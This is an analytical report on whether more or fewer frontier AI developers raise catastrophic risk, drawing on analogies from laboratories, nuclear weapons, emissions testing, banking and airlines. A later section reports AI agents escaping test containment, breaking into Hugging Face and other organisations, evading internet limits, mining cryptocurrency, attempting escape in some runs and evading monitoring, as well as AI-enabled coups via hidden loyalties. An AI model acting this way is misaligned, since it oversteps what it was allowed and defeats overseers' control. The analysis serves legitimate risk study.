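Most coups need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing those people's work. A leader could build AI systems that obey him personally, someone inside a company could give its AI systems hidden loyalties, or a small group could keep the most useful capabilities to itself.

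Concentration matters most for that last possibility. If several companies have comparable AI, others can use it to detect or resist a plot. A single project has no competitor pushing it to sell its best systems, so its leaders can more easily keep them private. Hadshar and Davidson add that fewer outsiders could discover a hidden loyalty, and that the project would probably be closely tied to the US government.

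More developers also mean more people who could attempt a coup. If one advanced system is enough to succeed, each new developer adds a chance of disaster, as with independent accidents. But each new developer makes success harder if a plotter needs to be stronger than everyone else combined, which seems closer to what a lasting seizure of power requires. Even then, several private developers would offer little protection against a head of state who could command all of them.

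A single developer could also gain exclusive control by outpacing its competitors, without a merger. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI improves itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. It also notes that competitors might soon catch up. If they did not, the number of organisations training near-frontier models would fall to one, and a rule against mergers would not have prevented it.

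A coup could kill thousands of people or nobody. Deaths in a violent coup would belong mainly in the separate tally of military deaths, and killings spread over years of dictatorship would not count as one incident. The argument is only partly about mass casualties, because Hadshar and Davidson care at least as much about the permanent loss of political freedom.

### Attacks by rival states

A single Western project would be harder to steal from, because it could use the government's best security, but a theft would also be worth more. For example, if centralising halved each attempt's chance of success from 10 to 5 per cent but raised the number of attempts from five to 12, the chance of at least one theft would rise from 41 to 46 per cent. Hadshar and Davidson also worry that attacks would start earlier, before the project's defences were ready.

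They mention a blockade of Taiwan, the source of most advanced chips, as another way for China to slow a centralised American project. Theft injures nobody directly, but a blockade could lead to a war with enormous casualties. It is uncertain how much of this danger comes from centralisation itself. Several American companies that depended on the same chips would be just as vulnerable, and China might fear their combined lead as much as a single project's.

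### One project against several

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a single Western project would probably be worse than several because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they are very unsure. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

Their conclusion depends on two hopes about government. The first is that regulation could restrain a race between Western companies, though the voluntary White House accord offers little support for this so far. The second is that the US government would provide or require strong security for several projects at once, but it still has no comprehensive system for doing so.

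They also put the risk of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals at less than 10 per cent, lower than many other researchers do. Someone who thought the risk was 50 per cent, and that a single project would substantially reduce it, could accept their whole argument about power and still prefer one project. Their analysis compares one project with several, so it provides little guidance on whether a world with 12 developers is safer than one with six.

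### Harms other than mass casualties

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state. His reason is that AI will control what information people receive. He thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown.

In the same report, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI safely. If he is right, a catastrophe could happen whether there is one developer or ten, so breaking up or merging companies would not remove the danger.

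LeCun is mainly concerned about democracy and culture. Control over information could kill many people in a single event if, for example, millions of people asked the same assistant how to escape a flood and it sent them the wrong way. But that would be another case of shared failure, and it could happen without anyone intending to control what people think. Someone who shares LeCun's priorities can reasonably accept more accidents in exchange for less centralised control, but his argument is not evidence that fewer developers would cause more mass-casualty incidents.

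## What other hazardous industries show

Nobody can yet compare the accident record of five AI developers with that of 15, but other industries allow something closer to that comparison. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs have multiplied, New York has thousands of competing vehicle inspectors, and the United States opened its banking and airline markets to new competitors.

### High-containment laboratories

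Laboratories that study infectious diseases work at one of four biosafety levels, of which levels 3 and 4 are the strictest. Before 1990 the United States had two level-4 laboratories. It built three more by 2000, and had built, started or planned another ten within a decade of the September 2001 attacks, according to *Oversight Without Obstruction*. Koblentz (2023) told a US House committee that the number of level-4 laboratories in operation, under construction or planned worldwide rose from 59 in 2021 to 69 in 2023. Level-3 laboratories are far more common, with 3,515 in 149 countries, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*.

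Risks rise with the number of laboratories and people working with dangerous pathogens, according to the biosecurity expert Filippa Lentzos in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Growing number of high-security pathogen labs around world raises concerns* (2023).

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk of a pandemic from experiments that make flu viruses transmissible between people. American laboratories working with tightly regulated pathogens recorded four worker infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. Records from a government research institute showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one a year for every 100 full-time workers. If a worker caught one of the modified flu viruses, the chance of it spreading around the world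 might be 5 to 60 per cent. Multiplying the infection rates by this chance gives a pandemic risk of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year from the first set of records, or 0.05 to 0.6 per cent per worker-year from the second.

Risk rises with the number of laboratories under the first rate, and with the amount of work under the second, however many laboratories share it. The records cannot show which is right. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* in effect uses the second, because it assumes that a quarter of the relevant research is American and multiplies an American risk estimate by four to get a world figure.

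Multiplying a rate by the number of laboratories also assumes that they all do equally dangerous work. If each of 3,515 laboratories had a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each year, together they would cause one every three months to three years on average. Pandemics don't happen that often, and most of these laboratories don't alter flu viruses. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites a count of 14 laboratories that in 2017 were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At the same rates, those 14 would have a combined 0.14 to 1.4 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each year.

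Even that range depends on how much one trusts each laboratory's precautions. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, the virologist Ron Fouchier started from the same infection data, allowed for the special precautions in his own experiments, and concluded that the experiments would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the risk is more than three million times higher. Doubling the number of laboratories would only double the risk, so this disagreement about precautions matters far more than the number of laboratories.

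Actual accidents are hard to count. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals and news reports and found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes. Procedural errors caused 69 per cent of the infections. Only 42 infections, or about two a year, involved pathogens clearly in the two most dangerous of four risk groups. If each of the world's level-3 laboratories had the American rate of 0.2 per cent a year, there would be about seven infections a year. Either many infections go unreported or most laboratories are safer than the American rate implies.

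*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a later review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. Covering three more years can hardly explain the difference from the earlier total, so the count evidently depends on how researchers search. Neither total is a rate per laboratory. Blacksell and colleagues suspect that infections have become rarer since the middle of the twentieth century, when one survey of about 5,000 American laboratories found 1,342. If they are right, infections became less frequent while high-containment laboratories multiplied.

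The worst accident in the review happened at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, which used expired disinfectant in 2019. It infected 10,528 people with brucellosis, 34 times the total number of laboratory infections in the review. A count of high-containment research laboratories could easily leave out such a factory.

The table gives a rough comparison of American figures over time. The data for 2004 to 2010 come from *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, and the data for 2023 come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

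| | 2004–2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People approved to handle the pathogens | 10,639 (in 2010) | 8,599 |
| Reported releases per year | 91 | 215 |
| Infected or ill workers per year | 1.6 | 1 |

Reports per approved person roughly tripled, but illnesses did not rise. Laboratories have probably become more willing to report, since the law requires them to report releases, which include any occupational exposure. The number of regulated organisations has barely changed, from 226 at the end of 2023 to 230 a year later, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. The program has recorded no deaths of laboratory workers since it began in 2003. An analyst who measured danger by reported near misses would have concluded that these laboratories were becoming much more dangerous.

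Laboratories are the closest match for the idea that each AI developer adds its own independent chance of an accident. Evidence from laboratories supports the claim that every operator has some accidents, but not that the chance is the same for each. The comparison is weakest on how harm spreads, because a laboratory infection usually begins with one worker, whom doctors can isolate, while a flaw in an AI model can reach millions of users on the day of its release.

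### Nuclear weapons

Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that the world could become more peaceful if more states had nuclear weapons. He reasoned that states start wars when they expect to win with bearable losses. Leaders become cautious when an opponent has even a few warheads that would survive a first strike, because a mistake would be ruinous. Waltz wanted the weapons to spread slowly so that new nuclear states would have time to learn.

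In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan objected that the military organisations controlling nuclear weapons from day to day follow rigid routines, protect their own interests and hide their mistakes. He drew on Charles Perrow's "normal accidents" theory that small faults in complex, fast-moving systems eventually combine in ways nobody planned for. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear, mistaking it for an intruder, and raised the alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm and sent pilots running to nuclear-armed fighters. In November 1979, a training tape made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack.

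Sagan offers strong evidence that near-accidents with nuclear weapons happen, but weak evidence on whether each additional nuclear-armed country adds them at the same rate, because most of his cases come from the United States, whose records are unusually open. Accidents there depended heavily on how the military operated its weapons. The US Defense Department has listed 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Nearly all happened by the end of 1968, the year the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock.

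The worldwide record cannot settle the dispute. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, compared with five in 1964, but the number of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths, from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. This makes it hard to separate the effect of more operators from the effect of fewer weapons. The nine states have held nuclear weapons for a total of about 500 state-years without an accidental nuclear explosion. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 0.6 per cent per state-year, or about 5 per cent a year for all nine.

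India and Pakistan fought a war at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Supporters of both Waltz and Sagan can cite this war, Waltz's because it stayed small and Sagan's because nuclear weapons didn't prevent it.

Waltz's argument resembles models of AI competition in which rivals slow down because a disaster would destroy them too. But the restraint he describes depends on knowing who would strike back, and a company whose AI system helps a terrorist faces lawsuits rather than military retaliation. Unlike nuclear states, AI companies also sell the public access to their technology.

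### Vehicle emissions testing

The best evidence that competition can weaken safety checks comes from New York State, where private garages test cars for pollution. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less. A garage earns far more from repairs over the years than from the test, and drivers whose cars fail are 11 per cent less likely to come back the following year. This gives garages a reason to pass cars that should fail.

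*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010, comparing each facility's pass rate with the number of rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. After adjusting for neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage, the pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival. Because 93 per cent of cars passed overall, this is equivalent to roughly one failure in 80 becoming a pass. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the effect levelled off at around the sixth.

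Garages in crowded areas might pass more cars for other reasons, such as learning tricks from their neighbours. Three comparisons suggest that competition for customers is responsible:

- At 442 sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose, nearby facilities did not raise the pass rate.
- Rivals had no measurable effect on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.
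- For cars built before 2001, whose test is easier to manipulate, each rival added 0.25 points. For newer cars it added nothing.

Each extra rival nearby raised new garages' pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for established garages. But with no rivals nearby, new garages' pass rate was almost one percentage point lower, so they were more lenient than established garages only when they had at least five rivals nearby.

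One rival has a small effect compared with the amount of cheating that happens anyway. Bennett and colleagues cite studies of an older type of test, which estimate that inspectors fraudulently pass 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should fail. Carmakers may respond to rivals in a similar way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of on-road emissions that linked fiercer competition to more cheating by manufacturers.

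Like a garage that tests car emissions, an AI developer whose users dislike refusals is tempted to relax its standards to keep customers. An outside auditor faces the same temptation if the developer chooses and pays it, as the White House accord allows. If developers could pick from many competing auditors, the least demanding might win the most work, even with only a handful of developers. The comparison with garages is looser for developers, who can also compete on price and capability. They might also be sued over a disaster, whereas a garage that passes a dirty car is never held responsible for the illnesses that follow.

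### Banking

Competition can also make a company take more risks by reducing what it stands to lose. A bank's licence is worth more when the law keeps competitors away, and a bank that fails loses its licence. Suppose a gamble adds $4 million to a bank's profits but has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the bank. On average, the gamble costs the bank 5 per cent of the value of its future profits, so it is worth taking only if those profits are worth less than $80 million. A bank whose future profits are worth $100 million would decline the gamble, but it would accept if new competitors halved that value.

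Michael Keeley tested this idea in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), using data on large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, when states were allowing more competition. He measured market power by comparing the market value of each bank's assets with their book value. Banks with more market power kept more capital and paid less interest on large deposits that insurance did not fully cover, which suggests that investors considered them safer. But good management could explain part of the result, because it makes a bank both more valuable and less likely to fail.

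John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò reached the opposite conclusion in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). In their model, banks with few competitors charge high interest on loans. Borrowers then keep little of the profit from a modest success, so they choose projects that could earn more but fail more often. Adding banks lowers interest rates, so borrowers choose safer projects. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo (2010) pointed out that lower rates also reduce the income banks use to cover bad loans. In their model, the risk of bank failure can fall and then rise as the number of banks grows.

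US states removed their limits on bank expansion at different times, so economists can compare banks that faced new competition with banks that did not yet face it. Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan (1998) found that loan losses and operating costs fell after states allowed banks to open branches statewide, largely because better banks took business from worse ones. Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin (2017) used the dates of the reforms and the distances between states to estimate how much competition each bank faced from other states, and found that more of this competition raised a bank's risk.

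The two findings can both be right, since competition may remove badly run banks and still lead the survivors to take more risks. Neither is much evidence about how the number of banks affects risk. As competition increased in the United States, the number of commercial banks fell from more than 14,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 8,000 by 2000.

Keeley's mechanism would apply to an AI developer whose expected profits shrink when rivals enter, as in Polborn's model of developers with a large or small prize to lose. But deposit insurance makes banks gamble more, because insured depositors have little reason to leave a reckless bank. AI companies have no equivalent guarantee, and their investors can lose everything.

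### Airlines

Until October 1978, a federal board decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress then opened the market but left safety rules with a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration. The number of licensed airlines roughly tripled by the mid-1980s before bankruptcies and mergers reduced it. The number of passengers rose from about 275 million in 1978 to about 465 million in 1990.

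The rate of fatal accidents per flight kept falling after airlines were deregulated. Nancy Rose's review of the evidence, *Fear of Flying?* (1992), found little sign that deregulation had made flying more dangerous. Better aircraft and navigation were improving safety over the same period, so the trend can't show whether the rate would have fallen faster without the new competition.

Comparisons between airlines come closer to answering the question, but their results conflict. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins (1989) found that airlines that had entered the market since 1978 had a considerably higher death risk per flight than established ones. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler (1989) used broader measures of safety and found no significant difference. Fatal crashes are so rare that one or two can completely change a new airline's record.

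Rose's earlier study, *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Lower profits were associated with more accidents and incidents later, particularly at smaller airlines. This supports the idea that struggling companies spend less on areas like maintenance and training. Competition could therefore reduce safety at financially weak airlines while the industry as a whole became safer.

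In May 1996, a plane flown by ValuJet, a low-cost airline that had started flying in 1993, crashed in Florida after oxygen generators loaded by a contractor caught fire. All 110 people on board died. Investigators blamed the contractor, ValuJet's supervision of it and the Federal Aviation Administration, which had not required fire protection in that type of cargo hold. A rule requiring it of every airline would have protected passengers however many airlines there were.

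Mergers later left four airlines with about four-fifths of domestic traffic. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Flying therefore became safer both as the number of airlines rose and as it fell. This is evidence against the claim that more competitors must mean more disasters in AI, at least where strong common rules exist. But airlines have a reason to be careful that AI developers partly lack, because a plane crash kills the airline's own customers and crew first.

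### Rules, liability and shared reports

The emissions data can be used to compare the effect of a rule with the effect of the number of operators. For cars built from 2001 onwards, New York required more of the car's internal checks to be complete before the test. The pass rate was about 3 percentage points lower under this stricter requirement, the same drop that would be expected from removing 12 nearby rivals for older cars. Some of the additional failures may have been due to incomplete checks rather than excess pollution, so the drop may overstate how much cheating the rule prevented. But competition also no longer had a measurable effect on the pass rate under the rule, which is harder to attribute to incomplete checks.

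The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that the select agent programme is the only part of American laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties, and that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research. A new privately funded laboratory could therefore add more risk than a new regulated one. Similarly, a new AI developer in a country without safety laws could add more risk than one in a country with them.

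Banking provides some direct evidence on how liability affects risk-taking. Before the 1930s, some American states could make shareholders of a failed bank pay an additional amount, up to the face value of their shares. Richard Grossman (2001) compared states and found that banks took less risk where shareholders had this double liability, except in periods of widespread financial distress. This supports making AI developers pay for the harm they cause, but no company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people.

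The strongest case for shared reporting comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA plane hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. In 1976 the government started a confidential system that lets crews report such errors to NASA with limited protection from penalties. More airlines can make such a system more useful, because each one supplies warnings to all the others.

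New technology and rules arrived over the same decades, so it is uncertain how much the reports themselves reduced accidents. An industry and government group that used shared data to choose safety improvements claimed an 83 per cent fall in the risk of death on American commercial flights between 1998 and 2008. However, there was no comparable group of airlines without those improvements against which to measure their effect.

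Regulation doesn't always weaken the effect of competition either. Thorsten Beck, Olivier De Jonghe and Glenn Schepens (2013) compared banks in many countries and found that competition increased fragility more where governments restricted what banks could do, and where lenders shared more information about borrowers. Information about borrowers differs from information about accidents, because sharing it makes competition fiercer. But the finding is still a reason not to assume that rules or exchanges of data will always make additional competitors harmless.

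The studies suggest that rules and incentives explain accidents better than the number of operators does. Competition does the most damage where customers want less safety, cheating is hard to detect and strangers suffer the harm. In these respects, AI today is more like emissions testing than airlines, because many of its safety commitments are voluntary and outsiders can check little of what developers do.

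Airlines also became as safe as they are today by spending decades investigating crashes, many of which killed more than 50 people. If the first serious AI accident could kill thousands, developers and regulators would have to learn mostly from near misses, which can easily mislead them, as laboratory reporting shows.

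## What AI developers' own incidents show

Since 2025, AI models have broken into several real organisations' computers, sometimes on a criminal's orders and sometimes during a developer's own tests. The table lists 12 near misses and other serious security failures that became public by December 2026. Nobody has reported an injury from any of them. It leaves out the suicides and attacks linked to chatbots, in which people died.

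| Developer and date | What happened | Cause as stated | Known harm | Known from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Outsiders could read an internal database | Database left open to the internet | Exposed chat records and access keys | Wiz, a security company |
| Anthropic, reported August 2025 | A criminal used Claude against at least 17 organisations, some in health care and emergency services | Misuse | Stolen data and ransom demands | Anthropic |
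| Anthropic, September 2025 | Hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations | Misuse by a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state | A few successful intrusions | Anthropic |
| Alibaba, reported December 2025 | An agent in training mined cryptocurrency on company computers | Side effect of training by trial and error | Diverted computing power | The researchers who trained it |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Models broke into three organisations during tests, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September | Wrongly configured tests | Harmful software ran on 15 systems | Anthropic |
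| OpenAI, July 2026 | Agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | Unusual test conditions, persistent models and interaction among agents | Access to a production database | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Meta, reported by August 2026 | A breach during security testing | Containment failure | No injuries reported | Press reports |
| Google, reported 2026 | An incident during security testing | Containment failure | No injuries reported | Press reports |
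| OpenAI, disclosed September 2026 | Agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurer | Misaligned models, in OpenAI's general description | Unauthorised access | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, disclosed September 2026 | Agents put 53 ChatGPT users' images online | The same | Loss of privacy | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | An agent in training evaded limits on its internet access | Restrictions that did not hold | None known | OpenAI |
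| Alibaba, reported October 2026 | The Qwen3.8 model allegedly tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test | Only the accuser's account | None known | Cohere, a rival developer |

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to City & State PA (2026). Business Standard reports that OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

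KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. OpenAI's post about the incident is dated 26 August on its *Security* page, six weeks after the attack. The same loss of control at a hospital could have interrupted treatment. But getting into a database is far less serious than injuring more than 50 people, so the incident is better evidence about containment than about casualties.

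On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. His office calls the intrusion "one of at least 80 cyber incidents" and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

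### Whether incidents follow the number of developers or their size

If each developer adds about the same risk, incidents should be spread fairly evenly over the six to eight developers near the frontier. OpenAI has four of the 12 entries and Anthropic three. This is only weak evidence of clustering, because if 12 incidents fell at random on eight equally risky developers, the two with the most would together have seven or more about a quarter of the time.

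Nine of the entries belong to the five companies whose compute Epoch AI has estimated. The table compares each company's count with the counts expected if the nine entries were split evenly and if they were split in proportion to the companies' compute.

| Developer | Incidents listed | Expected from an even split | Expected from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
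| Google | 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Meta | 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| xAI | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Compute fits the incidents slightly better, but nine incidents are far too few to choose between the two explanations. Google is the outlier, with the second-largest share of compute but only one entry.

The full number of incidents is much larger. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of them. According to Free Press Journal, these include every action an independent evaluator would consider a problem, such as trying to evade monitoring, and most are not known to have caused any real-world harm. It adds that laboratories run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low failure rate produces a large total.

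Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs, in tests designed so that it could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, a developer that ran a million such tests would record 15,000 attempts. If a smaller developer's model tried to escape in 3 per cent of runs, and the developer ran only 20,000 tests, it would record 600. The smaller developer's model would be more dangerous per run but would account for about 4 per cent of the two developers' combined attempts.

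Changes within each company are more informative than the totals. OpenAI and Anthropic were both near the frontier in 2024, when they reported nothing like the break-ins of 2026. The number of near-frontier developers has probably grown slowly if at all since then, while models have become much better at hacking and companies have let them work for longer without supervision. This suggests that capability and exposure predict near misses better than N does. N could still matter indirectly if rivalry is why companies built such models so soon.

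Several of the worst incidents also involved models that the public could not use. In late November, Business Standard reported concern among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI that some of their unreleased models might be too capable to release safely. Comparing only released models would therefore miss part of the capability gap between the leaders and everyone else.

### What companies don't report

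Neither xAI nor Moonshot AI appears among the 12 incidents. They may have had none, or theirs may not have become public. The expected number of public incidents is the number that happen multiplied by the share disclosed. A developer with 200 incidents, 2 per cent of them disclosed, would therefore have four on record, while a developer with 80, half of them disclosed, would have 40.

Even the companies that disclose the most make only some of their incidents public. According to the California suit, OpenAI notified dozens of organisations of intrusions by its agents, most of which had not been public before, Inc. Russia reports. The suit also names RubyGems, which distributes software, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. A coalition of 15 states had already asked OpenAI in August to be more open. Bonta's office says the company answered its subpoenas with little more than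 public material and redacted messages.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they mostly can't see, and their solution could work here. Suppose a developer finds n₁ of its own incidents, the affected organisations independently find n₂, and m incidents are on both lists. The developer has then found m/n₂ of the incidents that others noticed. If it found the same share of all incidents, the total is about:

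n₁ × n₂ / m

If the developer's list has 80 incidents, the other list has ten, and four are on both, the estimated total is 200, so the developer would have missed 120. The estimate will usually be too low because large incidents are easier for everyone to notice, so they are more likely to be on both lists. A regulator would also have to exclude cases that an organisation knew about only because the developer had told it.

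OpenAI has begun a pilot that gives Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce access to its internal systems, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring tools. Apollo will look for signs of sabotage by the models. It can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons or to protect trade secrets. The pilot may reveal more about OpenAI's incidents, but if other developers don't do the same, it will make comparisons harder by raising only OpenAI's count.

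### One testing contractor, several failures

Some of the incidents were not independent. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that breaches at the three companies involved the same contractor, Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities. Google's case also involved Irregular.

Up to four developers' failures may therefore have had a common cause, and counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence that each developer brings its own risk. If Irregular's tests were at fault, the same problem could have occurred with only two developers, provided both had hired Irregular. Anthropic described its tests as misconfigured, which might suggest instead that the developers gave Irregular models with the wrong settings. In that case, each company made its own mistake and the shared contractor matters less.

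The Irregular cases suggest that β, the share of failures with a common cause, is above zero for accidents in testing, but they are not enough to estimate its value, because they happened at different times and many other incidents remain secret. They show that one shared supplier can expose several competing developers, which could happen again if a few outside evaluators work inside all the leading companies.

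### How far safety practice differs

The most detailed comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. They graded against fixed standards rather than ranking the companies, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the areas for an overall score. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

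The table shows the companies' scores alongside their openness. The safety policy column uses METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which lists the 12 companies that had published such a policy by December 2025.

| Developer | Grade | Score | Answered the institute's survey | Published safety policy by December 2025 | Incidents listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
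| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | No | 2 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No | Yes | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No | 1 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No | No | 0 |

The five companies that answered the survey received the five highest scores. If answering were unrelated to the score, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but the survey also gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, and answering it is one of the indicators. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

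The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. It has to assume that official statements are true, and it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights. In its December 2025 release, it gave limited disclosure as one cause of the gap between the top three companies and the rest (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

The "current harms" grade depends less on companies' own reports, because it includes outside tests of their models and known incidents. Alibaba and Z.ai received a C- in this area, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In risk assessment, where the evidence comes largely from companies' own reports, the same two received an F and the leaders a C+. Some of the overall gap is therefore probably due to differences in how much the companies publish.

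The institute isn't neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit its open-weight approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection has some merit for indicators about a company's control over its users, but not for those about testing before release.

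The grades rest on evidence gathered up to 3 June, before the summer's incidents became public. The two companies with the best grades turned out to have the most known near misses. Their grades could still be fair, since these companies have more capable models, run more tests and publish more of what goes wrong. But the grades poorly predict how many incidents a company will report.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 published safety policies on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent. The scores do not measure the companies' conduct, and many of the policies are too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has kept its promises.

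The share of employees working on safety is a cruder measure, but it can be estimated without the companies' help. Mint reports that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched public profiles and websites and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figure was too low but did not provide a better one. xAI did not reply.

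### Tests of the models themselves

Testing models directly partly avoids the disclosure problem. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, runs standard tests on models from 15 developers and combines their capability and safety scores into a risk index for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Its *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas in the third quarter of 2025. The loss-of-control index rose sharply for xAI's Grok, and the biological risk index rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan. Risk from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models peaked early in the other three areas and then fell.

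In Concordia's tests, open-weight models scored about as well on safety as closed ones, except on biology, where they scored notably lower. But Concordia tests models as their developers supply them, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, so it can pose a greater risk of misuse than a closed model with the same score. The tests also use fixed sets of questions, which developers can train for, and don't measure how a company contains its agents during development.

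Later editions, listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, suggest a mixed trend. In May 2026 Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, but it had just launched a new version of its platform, so the new figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

The US government's CAISI found larger differences in 2025. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own computers, without any filters DeepSeek may use on its own service. The result is therefore a fair measure of what an attacker could do with a download, but it may understate how well DeepSeek protects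 its own users. CAISI also belongs to a government that is competing with China. Its 2026 finding of weak safeguards in Moonshot's Kimi K3 is harder to dismiss, because Britain's AISI took part in that assessment.

Safeguards vary widely among American companies as well. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* tested four leading American models and found that the estimated cost of defeating their safeguards differed by more than a hundredfold.

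### Whether late entrants are less careful

The three companies with an F in the safety index, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023 and are the youngest on the list. But the next youngest, Anthropic, was founded in 2021 and has the highest score. Meta has had an AI laboratory since 2013 and received only a D+.

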